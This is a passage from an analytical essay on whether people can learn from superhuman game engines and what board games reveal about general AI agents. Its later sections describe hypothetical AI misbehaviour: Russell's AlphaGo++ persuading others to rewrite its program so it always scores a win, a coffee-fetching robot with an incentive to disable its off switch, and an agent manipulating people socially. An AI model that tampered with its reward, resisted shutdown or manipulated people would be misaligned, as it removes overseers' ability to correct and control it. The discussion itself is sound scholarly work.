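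They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. If the stronger version has learned something that the weaker one lacks, such positions are a good place to look for it, and it must have appeared late in training. The researchers then ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. They looked for the simplest vector *v* with that property:

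$$\min\|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v^{\top}z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T$$

Here *z*⁺ is the activations *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*⁻ is those at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries leaves most of them at zero. As printed, the conditions would allow *v* to be all zeros, so a working version has to require the chosen line to score higher by a minimum amount.

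To illustrate the calculation, suppose a layer has only three activations, and AlphaZero's search has chosen one line and rejected another.

| Moves into the line | Activations, chosen line | Activations, rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |

The middle activation is 0.6 higher in the chosen line at every step, while the other two are sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The simplest vector that separates the lines therefore measures only the middle activation. In AlphaZero, the same calculation involves thousands of activations and many more conditions.

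Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the concept is weaker along the chosen line.

A vector that separates the lines in one position may not apply anywhere else. The researchers therefore searched for other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. In one prototype, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking Black's king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they warn that any label oversimplifies it.

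### The two filters

The search produced many vectors, including some that were useless and others that represented concepts people already had. Schut and colleagues removed these in two stages, and what they removed affects how much we can conclude from the grandmasters' results.

The researchers first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then checked how often the two agreed on prototypes outside the training set. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games to see how much any lesson from a stronger player would help.

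For the concepts the paper illustrates, students improved much more when trained on prototypes than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student performed as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But these students also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was not specific to the concept.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. The paper attributes the figure to the rule for choosing a student and does not report how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn, so we can't use the figure to judge how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is hard to teach.

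The remaining concepts then had to be new to people. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and for each set they found the main directions along which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first *k* directions of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

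The directions *u*ʰ come from human games and *u*ᵃ from AlphaZero's. A positive score means AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching stage. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching stage and 17 or 18 passed both.

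Schut and colleagues had some evidence that AlphaZero contained something new to find. In one of the network's last layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from grandmasters' games. The difference is only about 5 per cent, and a direction of variation may not correspond to useful knowledge.

The novelty score compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach, which only approximates a comparison of what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games. The researchers accept that a concept may closely resemble known ones, such as sacrificing material for long-term advantage, and still be new in the kind of position where it applies.

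### Four grandmasters and a bishop move

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's discussion of the study. All four have held world championship titles of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts, different from those given to the others, in three phases:

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept, choosing a move and describing their thinking.
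2. They studied the same puzzles again, this time with the lines of play AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts, without AlphaZero's lines.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
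|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than out of the 15 it lists. The total is nearly the same either way.

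In one puzzle from the first phase, White is to play the ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5. Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, and it then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. This takes White an extra move, but it leaves Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7, which makes Black's king easier to attack.

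A few moves later, whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7 can decide the game. In one line, White wins a pawn with the queen, and Black moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and the pawn won earlier, normally a bad trade. White stands better in the resulting position if Black's pawn is on h6, but is losing if it is on h7.

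Black can avoid this line, but the bishop move has a second justification. The blogger shows that if the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can get a good position by exchanging knights and preparing to advance the f-pawn. That advance is less effective once the pawn is on h6.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, and in one line it later sacrifices a pawn that helps shelter its own king. The grandmaster missed the idea in both puzzles. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, they called the queen move useful but the later pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

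Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They also measured how its vector relates to those of known concepts and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of what the concept involves, but a player couldn't use them to decide when to put the bishop on g5.

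After the lessons, scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, includes examples of unsuccessful learning. It also quotes a grandmaster's comment that a position was "very complicated - not easy to understand what to do", and another comment, made after seeing AlphaZero's solution, that an idea was hard to spot. Players who can see a move's merit after being shown it have reached the second degree of understanding, but may still be unable to use the idea in a new position.

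### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

Eleven more correct answers from four people is a small result, and five of the eleven came from the grandmaster who had solved no puzzles at first. The fourth grandmaster hardly improved. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Their standard error of 0.12 would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but it looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and increased by 11 puzzles overall, the usual calculation gives at least 0.3.

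A simpler check counts only whether each concept's score went up or down. If both had been equally likely for the ten concepts whose score changed, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of at least eight going up. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we can't rule it out. Random assignment of the puzzles prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

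The paper reports no human control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles between the two tests. The researchers made this kind of comparison with the student network and found that some of the benefit didn't depend on the particular concept taught. Without the same comparison for people, we don't know how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the concepts they studied.

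The grandmasters may have learned only what sort of answer to expect. A player who notices that AlphaZero's solution is often a quiet move that looks wrong could begin to distrust the first natural move that comes to mind. That habit could raise the player's score without any grasp of the separate concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that top players should be less open to the effect than weaker players because they already look for non-obvious moves when they analyse. This is reasonable, but the players had to infer three or four unlabelled concepts from four examples of each, and a general lesson about AlphaZero's style would have been easier to learn.

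The puzzles could have separated the two explanations if the strange move had been wrong in some of them. For example, a position could resemble the bishop puzzle but differ just enough to make the natural move to e3 correct. A player who understood why the pawn on h6 matters would choose e3 there, while one who had learned only to prefer strange moves would miss it.

The blogger doubts that the concepts were new to the grandmasters. Provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea, and a strong player may consider it but reject it after missing a critical move several steps later. In that case, AlphaZero's advantage in the puzzle is that it calculates better. This is a serious objection to the claim that the concepts were new, but it is a less convincing explanation of the grandmasters' improvement, because studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player much better at calculating.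 They might instead have learned which familiar ideas to consider more carefully in which positions. Schut and colleagues would count that as knowledge, since they suggest that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which concepts they connect with which positions.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect standard. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the policy networks' move probabilities in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening in which many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two gave a similar probability to the other reply. A player who didn't choose a given network's top move could still have chosen an equally good one. The grandmasters' puzzles came from AlphaZero's full search, and there are clear reasons for its choice in the bishop puzzle, but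 some answers marked wrong may have been good moves.

Agreement with the machine is still a sensible measure of whether people can use its ideas. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test. A person who has studied a "superhuman chess concept" would rate how strongly it is present in new positions, and researchers would compare those ratings with the machine's. This would test understanding of the concept more directly than asking for a move, because a grandmaster might recognise the concept and still miscalculate, or find the right move for another reason.

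### How far the result reaches

Both filters made success more likely. Every concept the grandmasters saw had already improved another network's play, and the researchers had discarded about 98 per cent of the candidates. The experiment is therefore evidence that humans can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it doesn't show how much, because nobody tried to teach grandmasters the discarded concepts.

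The discarded concepts do not show that most of what AlphaZero learned is beyond human understanding. Some vectors probably represented familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. The student was also a network with the same design as its teacher, and a concept that is easy for such a network might be hard for a person, or the reverse. Better examples or a human teacher could have made a concept that failed the filter learnable.

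The method also limited what the researchers could find. They looked for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations and tried to explain each plan with one concept, although a plan may combine several. Newer techniques split a network's activations into many features, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes earlier work that used one of these techniques to find tactical concepts in a chess transformer. Nobody can yet list all the knowledge encoded in AlphaZero and count the parts a person could learn.

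Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They think the concepts lie at "the frontier of human understanding", meaning that top players lack them but can acquire them with help. They chose world-class players because they suspected that only people already near the frontier could do this, so the experiment provides very little evidence about what a club player could learn from the same puzzles. One of the four players in the study, Kramnik, had worked on AlphaZero research for years, and the published scores don't show which player earned which score.

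Premise 3 doesn't require people to understand everything that makes an engine superior. The results seem to show that four of the best players in the world learned to use some of AlphaZero's ideas some of the time after studying a few examples, though they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. For most readers, the bishop puzzle may be the most useful evidence. Anyone who knows the rules can follow why the pawn's position matters, even if they would never have found the move, and so can understand one thing AlphaZero did better than a grandmaster.

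### Putting the network's judgement into words

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples to avoid translating them into language. They expected any description to sound like existing concepts because it would have to use existing words. They also suggested that grandmasters might learn more by trying their own moves against AlphaZero and seeing its replies.

Since then, others have tried to get explanations in English. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that superhuman systems have become easier to learn from now that some models can explain their moves. Queen, which Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released in October 2026, connects a network from Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. The language model takes the network's activations as input, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model'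 Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports ratings of 2,987 for the Leela network, 2,697 for Queen and 514 for the language model without the network.

These ratings show that Queen's skill comes almost entirely from the Leela network, and that some of it is lost before the language model writes down a move. They don't show that the network favoured the move for the reasons Queen gives, because a language model trained on a lot of chess commentary could produce a plausible reason for almost any move. If grandmasters who studied Queen's explanations then found more of Leela's moves in new positions than grandmasters who had seen only the moves, that would be good evidence that the explanations contain some of what the network has learned.

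## What players have learned from machines over decades

The study of four grandmasters covered a few dozen puzzles. Chess players have studied machines since the late 1970s, and Go professionals since 2016, so their experience is a much larger test of whether people can understand play better than their own. Endgame databases were the first machines to play some positions perfectly, and masters found them very hard to learn from.

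### Perfect play without principles

These databases are the endgame tables mentioned earlier. To build one for a particular set of pieces, a program starts from checkmates and works backwards. If White can move to a position where Black is checkmated, White wins in one move. If every legal move for Black leads to a position that White wins, Black loses. The program repeats these two steps until it finds no more wins or losses, and every remaining position is a draw.

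*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes plans for a database of the chess endgame with a queen against two bishops. The two kings have 462 arrangements if rotations and reflections of the board count as the same. Each bishop can stand on any of the 32 squares of its colour and the queen on any of 64, which makes 462 × 32 × 32 × 64, or about 30 million positions. The database stores how many moves each win takes but not the reasons for any move.

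Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, built an early database for the chess ending of queen against rook. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win "quite easy", then repeatedly failed to achieve it. One was Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had been United States champion. Rubery writes in *Mark Rubery Chess* that in 1978 Thompson's program Belle held out against Browne for the 50 moves that allow a player to claim a draw. Browne prepared for a rematch and won it, capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. Rubery explains that the ending looks easy in tournaments because human defenders rarely know how to make it hard.

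The endgame of two bishops against a knight was harder still. Players had assumed that the defender could usually draw, partly because of a defensive formation that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's database showed that the bishops win from almost every position. *A Prophecy Fulfilled*, published in the endgame magazine EG, presented the discovery as evidence that computers could change endgame theory.

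John Roycroft, the editor of EG, had suggested the calculation to Thompson. Roycroft had already mastered the ending of rook against knight, playing it without a mistake in a test against a database. He then tried to learn the new ending, and the researchers tested him before and after he had unlimited access to Thompson's database. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he achieved only partial mastery.

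Roycroft divided one of the longest wins, in which White needs 66 moves to capture the knight, into five phases. The purpose of the third phase is clear, as White is trying to reach one of only four known positions that drive Black's king out of the old formation for good. The fourth phase takes more than 20 moves that no textbook covered, and Roycroft wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery", which describes how the play felt to a human reader more than why it worked.

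### Thirteen masters and 71 moves

Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, wanted to know whether other experts could do better with an even harder ending. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and endgame specialists a perfect 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought its complexity had awed the others, though some may not have had time to analyse 71 moves.

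One reply said there seemed to be no distinct phases. Another put the breaks after moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third after moves 10 and 43. The third also compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen, with the king looking on like the shepherd. The comparison conveys the aim well, but it would not help anyone choose between two queen moves.

The master who gave the most detailed reply doubted that the phases existed outside the descriptions, asking "are they really there?" Every manoeuvre this master could identify was already known. The master added that the computer might have used new ones, which might have gone unnoticed because they were new. Researchers had the same difficulty with AlphaZero's network, where probes could find only the concepts someone had thought to look for.

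People may still be able to understand the ending, although the masters could not explain this line. A database gives the fastest win, even if a slightly slower one would be much easier to explain. As the same master pointed out, a player needs only an organised procedure that wins. Players also learned from the database that most of these positions are wins, which gave them a reason to play on where they might have agreed to a draw.

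Engines that learn may be easier for people to learn from than databases. A database can treat each of 30 million positions separately, but a neural network has to choose moves in positions it has never seen, so it must rely on patterns that hold across many positions. People may be able to learn some of those patterns.

### Michie's test for a machine that teaches

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, and *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) later turned them into an experiment. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also state what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong standard, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data alone.

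The experiment used an invented chemistry problem. Students saw which substances turned into which others through two kinds of reaction, along with examples of pairs that did or did not count as "exothermic". The hidden rule was that a pair counted if two reactions in a row led from one substance to the other. This rule has the same structure as "grandparent", a parent of a parent, but the chemical labels disguised the similarity.

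Of the 22 students who looked for the rule themselves, one found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. Muggleton and colleagues then showed them four short rules that a learning program had produced from the examples, and their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21 students who saw the rules without first searching for them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. This suggests the improvement did not depend on searching the examples or taking the test first.

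This is good evidence that people can use an idea they could not find, but the idea was small enough to state completely in four lines of logic. Nobody can write out AlphaZero's knowledge of chess that way. Muggleton and colleagues imagine a snail whose neural network has learned to play Go like an expert but which could never explain its play to other snails. AlphaGo and KataGo can't explain their play either. They fail even Michie's strong standard, because they give moves and estimates instead of rules. His question about teaching still applies to them, because professionals can study an engine's games as they had studied human games for generations.

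### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had suggested that players learned most from engines in that part.

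KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after each move played and after the move it would have chosen instead. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 56 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gives 53 per cent, the professional scores 97.

Scores improved little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol and the appearance of other superhuman programs in 2017. After 2016, players also began to leave known sequences earlier, even though the growing record of past games should have made new sequences appear later. A move counts as novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the collection contains. More than half of novel moves come before move 10.

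The table gives average quality in percentage points, compared with ordinary moves before the change. The figures combine the coefficients from the researchers' regression, which adjusts for the player and the move number.

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, the gain of 0.60 for other moves would add up to about 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an opponent who had not improved. The regression compares players with themselves, so the rise does not come only from a stronger generation replacing a weaker one.

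Shin and colleagues suggest that engines improved play partly by encouraging players to try new moves. The novel moves themselves can account for very little of the improvement, because each game has only one, and even a gain of 1.11 points on that move is about 3 per cent of the total gain over 60 moves. New openings might have led to better moves later, but the regression does not test this, and the researchers leave the causal question open.

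The improvement followed 66 years of little change, which is strong evidence that engines caused it. Shin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Choi and others as confirming the rise in quality. But every professional lived through the same change, so the study has no comparison group without engines. The study also evaluates moves with KataGo, one of the programs that players learn from, so a player who adopts its mistakes would score well for them.

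### Lee Sedol on the next generation

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, thinks the best players are now far stronger than he is. At an event in Seoul in September 2026, he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo to that between "heaven and earth" and said he would now need handicap stones, according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. He attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI.

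Lee's comparison of himself with Shin Jinseo, the current champion, cannot show how much engines contributed to Shin's strength, because Lee is retired and years out of practice, and Shin might have surpassed him anyway. Lee's account of what separates today's professionals is more informative. He said that understanding about three of every ten moves an engine suggests is enough to be a top-ranked player. This is only his impression, but it suggests that even leading professionals cannot explain most of the moves engines show them.

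Lee also said that after several years of study, players understand engines much better and have begun to play a human kind of Go again, using the engines' patterns as a basis for their own ideas. That would be hard to do by copying alone, though the way they prepare also gives them many chances to copy. 장 reports that professionals used to rest or look through game records the day before a game, and now practise against engines until shortly before it starts. 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, writes that Shin Jinseo spent more than a month preparing the strategy that beat KataGo with two handicap stones.

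### Chess after AlphaZero

Chess players have a fuller written account of what AlphaZero does well. *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the chess writer Natasha Regan, describes general themes in its games. AlphaZero often cramps the enemy king by pushing a rook's pawn (one that starts on the edge of the board) far forward. It also gives up material to keep its own pieces active and its opponent's restricted, sometimes with no immediate way to win the material back.

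Club players can understand these themes and try them. AlphaZero's effect on top-level chess is harder to judge than AlphaGo's effect on Go, because chess engines had beaten the world champion 20 years before AlphaZero appeared and professionals were already preparing with them. Chess had no sudden change from studying people to studying machines, so a comparison of games before and after 2017 would mix AlphaZero's influence with that of ordinary engines, which were also improving.

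The grandmaster study is weak evidence that reading about AlphaZero's style helps players only to a limited extent. AlphaZero's games and the book had been available for years, yet the four players found its move in only a quarter of the puzzles before studying the solutions. The researchers had chosen ideas that were rare in human games, so this does not show that the players had learned nothing from AlphaZero. But a player can know that AlphaZero often advances a rook's pawn without knowing when to do so, and the same advance can expose the player's own king.

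### Imitation or understanding?

A professional could improve by memorising an engine's moves without knowing the reasons for them. Shin and colleagues ran several checks on this explanation:

- About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves also improved after 2016.
- Quality rose after move 20 as well, through move 50, although 99 per cent of games had already become new by move 21.
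- Players responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which should have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.
- Novel moves came earlier even among those that differed from KataGo's choice. This remained true when the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the record, as if they predated the change.

These results rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which players repeat KataGo's first choices from the start of the game, but they don't rule out memorisation of shorter sequences. Go players memorise many patterns that fill only one corner, and they can use one at move 30 in a board position that no one has seen before. A player could also have learned a good move from a different engine, or memorised KataGo's second choice. Players can also look up and memorise common departures by an opponent.

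A better test, as with the grandmasters' puzzles, would include positions where the usual engine move is wrong. Researchers could take a corner sequence that professionals adopted from engines, find positions where stones elsewhere on the board make another move better, and see which players still continue the sequence. To check that this habit came from engines, they would also need to test similar players who had not yet studied the sequence.

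Chess960, where memorised openings are useless, offers another test. If years of engine study have improved players' judgement, their moves should have improved there too. A player might get better at Chess960 just by calculating more accurately, so researchers would need to focus on quiet positions, where the best move depends on a long-term plan.

KataGo's known mistakes would most clearly distinguish players who imitate it from players who understand the game. An imitator would leave a large ring of stones to die, as KataGo does, while a player who understands why groups live would save the stones. The quality score that Shin and colleagues used could not show which player was right, because it relies on KataGo's own evaluations.

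## Where the comparison with a general agent fails

Board games are unusually convenient problems, which is a difficulty for premise 4, the claim that what people grasp about an engine's superiority carries over to an agent that is smarter than humans in general. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) lists seven features of a problem that affect how researchers have to design an agent. Six are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can see everything relevant, whether it knows the rules and whether the world changes while it is thinking. The seventh is whether it has to plan over a short, medium or long period. Together they give 192 kinds of problem (2⁶ × 3). Russell noted that AlphaZero worked only for two-player games with known rules, separate moves and nothing hidden, and that its approach would not work at all for driving, teaching or running a government.

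A lesson from AlphaZero's play can hold outside board games even if its method fails there. For example, a chess sacrifice shows that a stronger agent may accept a visible loss for a hidden gain, and that lesson doesn't depend on the rules of chess. So for each difference between a game and the world, we need to ask whether the lessons depend on it.

### An exact copy of the world

A game-playing engine can search by trying moves and undoing them on an exact copy of the game, because its program contains all the rules. Nobody has an exact copy of an economy or a war to test decisions on, and people can rarely undo the decisions they make in the real one.

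In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that this also affects learning. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after *H* actions, and each action has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The agent reaches the reward with probability (1 − *p*)^*H*. If *p* is 2 per cent, it succeeds 13 per cent of the time over 100 actions, but only about twice in a billion attempts over 1,000. An agent that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from. Barak and Edelman think AlphaZero avoided this problem partly because a game has few legal moves and the program can return to any position to try something else. Self-play also helps, because one side wins every game that isn't a draw, however badly both sides play.

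An agent could plan without rules from a programmer if it learned its own model of how things work. AlphaZero's successor MuZero planned with a learned model and played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero. People also plan journeys and careers without exact models. But an agent with an approximate model can't foresee outcomes as reliably as a chess engine can. If Stockfish has searched every reply and found checkmate, the checkmate is certain. A plan based on an approximate model can fail because the model is wrong, even if the agent reasons well.

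### Legal moves and a clear result

A chess engine chooses from a list of about 35 moves, so it never has to think of options that nobody has listed. Someone who wants to win an election does, and thinking of such options is a large part of intelligence. To show how closed AlphaGo's world is, Russell imagines giving it the goal of visiting a planet that orbits the star Proxima Centauri. AlphaGo gets the rules of Go from one piece of code that generates legal moves and another that determines who has won. It cannot inspect either, so it would search billions of sequences of Go moves without discovering that none leads to another star.

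People seriously consider only a few of the options they have. AlphaGo's move 37 was legal, but professionals had learned not to look at moves of that kind. The move is a real example of a better player finding value in an option that others had dismissed, but people can't learn from it what it would be like to face an agent that invents new kinds of action.

The rules of a game also determine who has won. In other areas programmers have to define success themselves, and Russell mentions dozens of cases in which they got it wrong. In one, researchers wanted a simulation to evolve fast-moving creatures, and it produced enormously tall ones that moved fast by falling over.

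This difference barely weakens the idea of an agent with a fixed goal, because the goal could be perfectly clear, such as counting grains of sand. But game engines make it seem easier than it is to give an agent the goal people intended. Even in Go there was a small gap between the system's goal and what people expected, since AlphaGo gave up points that spectators thought it would keep.

### Equal forces

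Both sides in chess begin with the same pieces, so a win is evidence of skill, whereas agents in the world can begin with very unequal resources. The online essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that intelligence cannot make up for every disadvantage. (ANI and AGI stand for artificial narrow intelligence and artificial general intelligence.) The essay puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. Starting without its queen would therefore lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it reliably. Actual games in which an engine starts with fewer pieces support the general point, although engines can learn to play much better from such positions.

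A chess player who starts a queen down can get another only by moving a pawn all the way across the board. An agent that starts with little money or equipment may be able to earn, borrow or steal more, so its initial handicap matters less if the agent has time and nobody stops it. Chess results are not evidence of how often those conditions hold. They support only the conclusion that being smarter is not enough to win from every starting position.

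### Nothing to gain outside the board

Chess engines pursue many things besides checkmate, but only as means to it. AlphaZero learned to value material, mobility and king safety because these help win games, and engines restrict their opponents' options for the same reason.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an agent in the physical world would have similar reasons to gather resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on his website, explains that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes better outcomes possible. Agents with very different goals would therefore all tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly opposed this. His example is a robot that gets utility from winning as many chess games as possible.

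Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects this argument. On this view, a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities that its programmers gave it to search, so no amount of computing power could lead the program to pursue checkmate by means outside that set.

Russell's discussion of AlphaGo helps to settle the disagreement. AlphaGo's world consists only of the Go board. It has no information about the computer it runs on, the code that decides who has won, or its opponent, so it cannot tamper with the code to give itself a win. Russell then imagines a more intelligent version, AlphaGo++, which does not assume that the board is all there is, because that assumption leaves too much unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, AlphaGo++ works out how its computer operates and concludes that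 other beings must exist. It places stones in patterns to communicate with them and eventually persuades them to change its program so that it always receives the score for a win.

The critic of Omohundro is right that more computing power would not turn AlphaGo into AlphaGo++, because AlphaGo would use it to search more Go positions. But AlphaGo's model of the world confines it, and the goal of winning at a board game would not confine an agent with a broader model. Omohundro's chess robot has reason to protect its power supply because it can lose power and cannot win games without it. In an article for Scientific American, Russell makes the same point about a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

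A player whose pieces have slowly run out of good squares against Stockfish knows something about how an agent might deal with an obstacle. But the rules of chess make the player Stockfish's opponent, so the game cannot show when people would be obstacles to an agent with some other goal.

### How comprehensible superior play is

The essay on chess and AGI draws a reassuring conclusion from AlphaZero. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and its network contained many human concepts. Experts can understand most of its moves, sometimes after trying out a few continuations. Engines also didn't transform human chess. The accuracy of play in world championship matches did not jump suddenly in the 2000s or 2010s.

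The author concludes from this that a superintelligence would give advice that people would recognise. If people asked it how to make more paperclips, it would recommend good equipment, cheap metals and factories near sources of energy, as a management consultant might. If they asked it for a fusion power plant, it would still need to run experiments, though it might choose them better and learn more from each.

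The author counts a move as comprehensible if an expert can give pros and cons that explain why it is a top candidate, without having to explain why it is better than another candidate. This standard is too low to show that people can keep up. Someone could find every AlphaZero move reasonable and still lose every game, because much of its advantage lies in choosing between reasonable moves. Before the four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's ideas, they picked its move in only a quarter of the puzzles. The evidence supports the claim that superior play would look familiar to people, but they might still be unable to produce it.

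Several readers replied that chess is a poor sample. One pointed out that Go programs play openings that experts had thought bad, such as invading the corner early at the point three lines in from both edges, and that people have since adopted them. Another suggested that AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts because chess doesn't contain any. This reader argued that the physical world does seem to contain some, since living things already run on molecular machinery far smaller than anything in a factory.

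In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky argued that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well known. No superintelligence could beat a short computer program at noughts and crosses, because perfect play is simple. At the other extreme, 21st-century Russia could easily defeat all of 11th-century Earth with tanks. He placed chess between these cases but much closer to noughts and crosses.

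Another reader asked why this should be obvious, since the returns to intelligence might diminish faster in a complicated domain. The reader also objected that the example relies on Russia's economy and equipment. If 200 people arrived in the 11th century with only modern knowledge, it is far from clear that they could conquer the world. I think this objection succeeds against the example, which mixes intelligence with resources and with knowledge built up over many generations. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between games.

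That comparison is suggestive, but it rests on three games, and Go and chess differ in more than complexity. Go professionals may have been more shocked partly because they encountered superhuman play so suddenly.

More complicated domains probably leave more room above the best human performance. Noughts and crosses leaves none, while Go leaves enough for KataGo to give the world's top player two stones and win a game. But this room helps a smarter agent only if better thinking can produce the improvement. A perfect forecast of next year's weather would be far better than any we have, but no amount of thought could produce one from today's measurements.

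Many important problems may lie somewhere between Go and the weather. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* asks whether a superintelligence could find a cure for ageing without decades of large trials. It also raises the possibility of "social 12-D chess", in which an agent manipulates people well enough to bring about any social outcome it wants. We can't learn from board games whether such things are possible, because in chess and Go the agent can see everything it needs to work out the best move.

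### Whether the advantage lasts over long horizons

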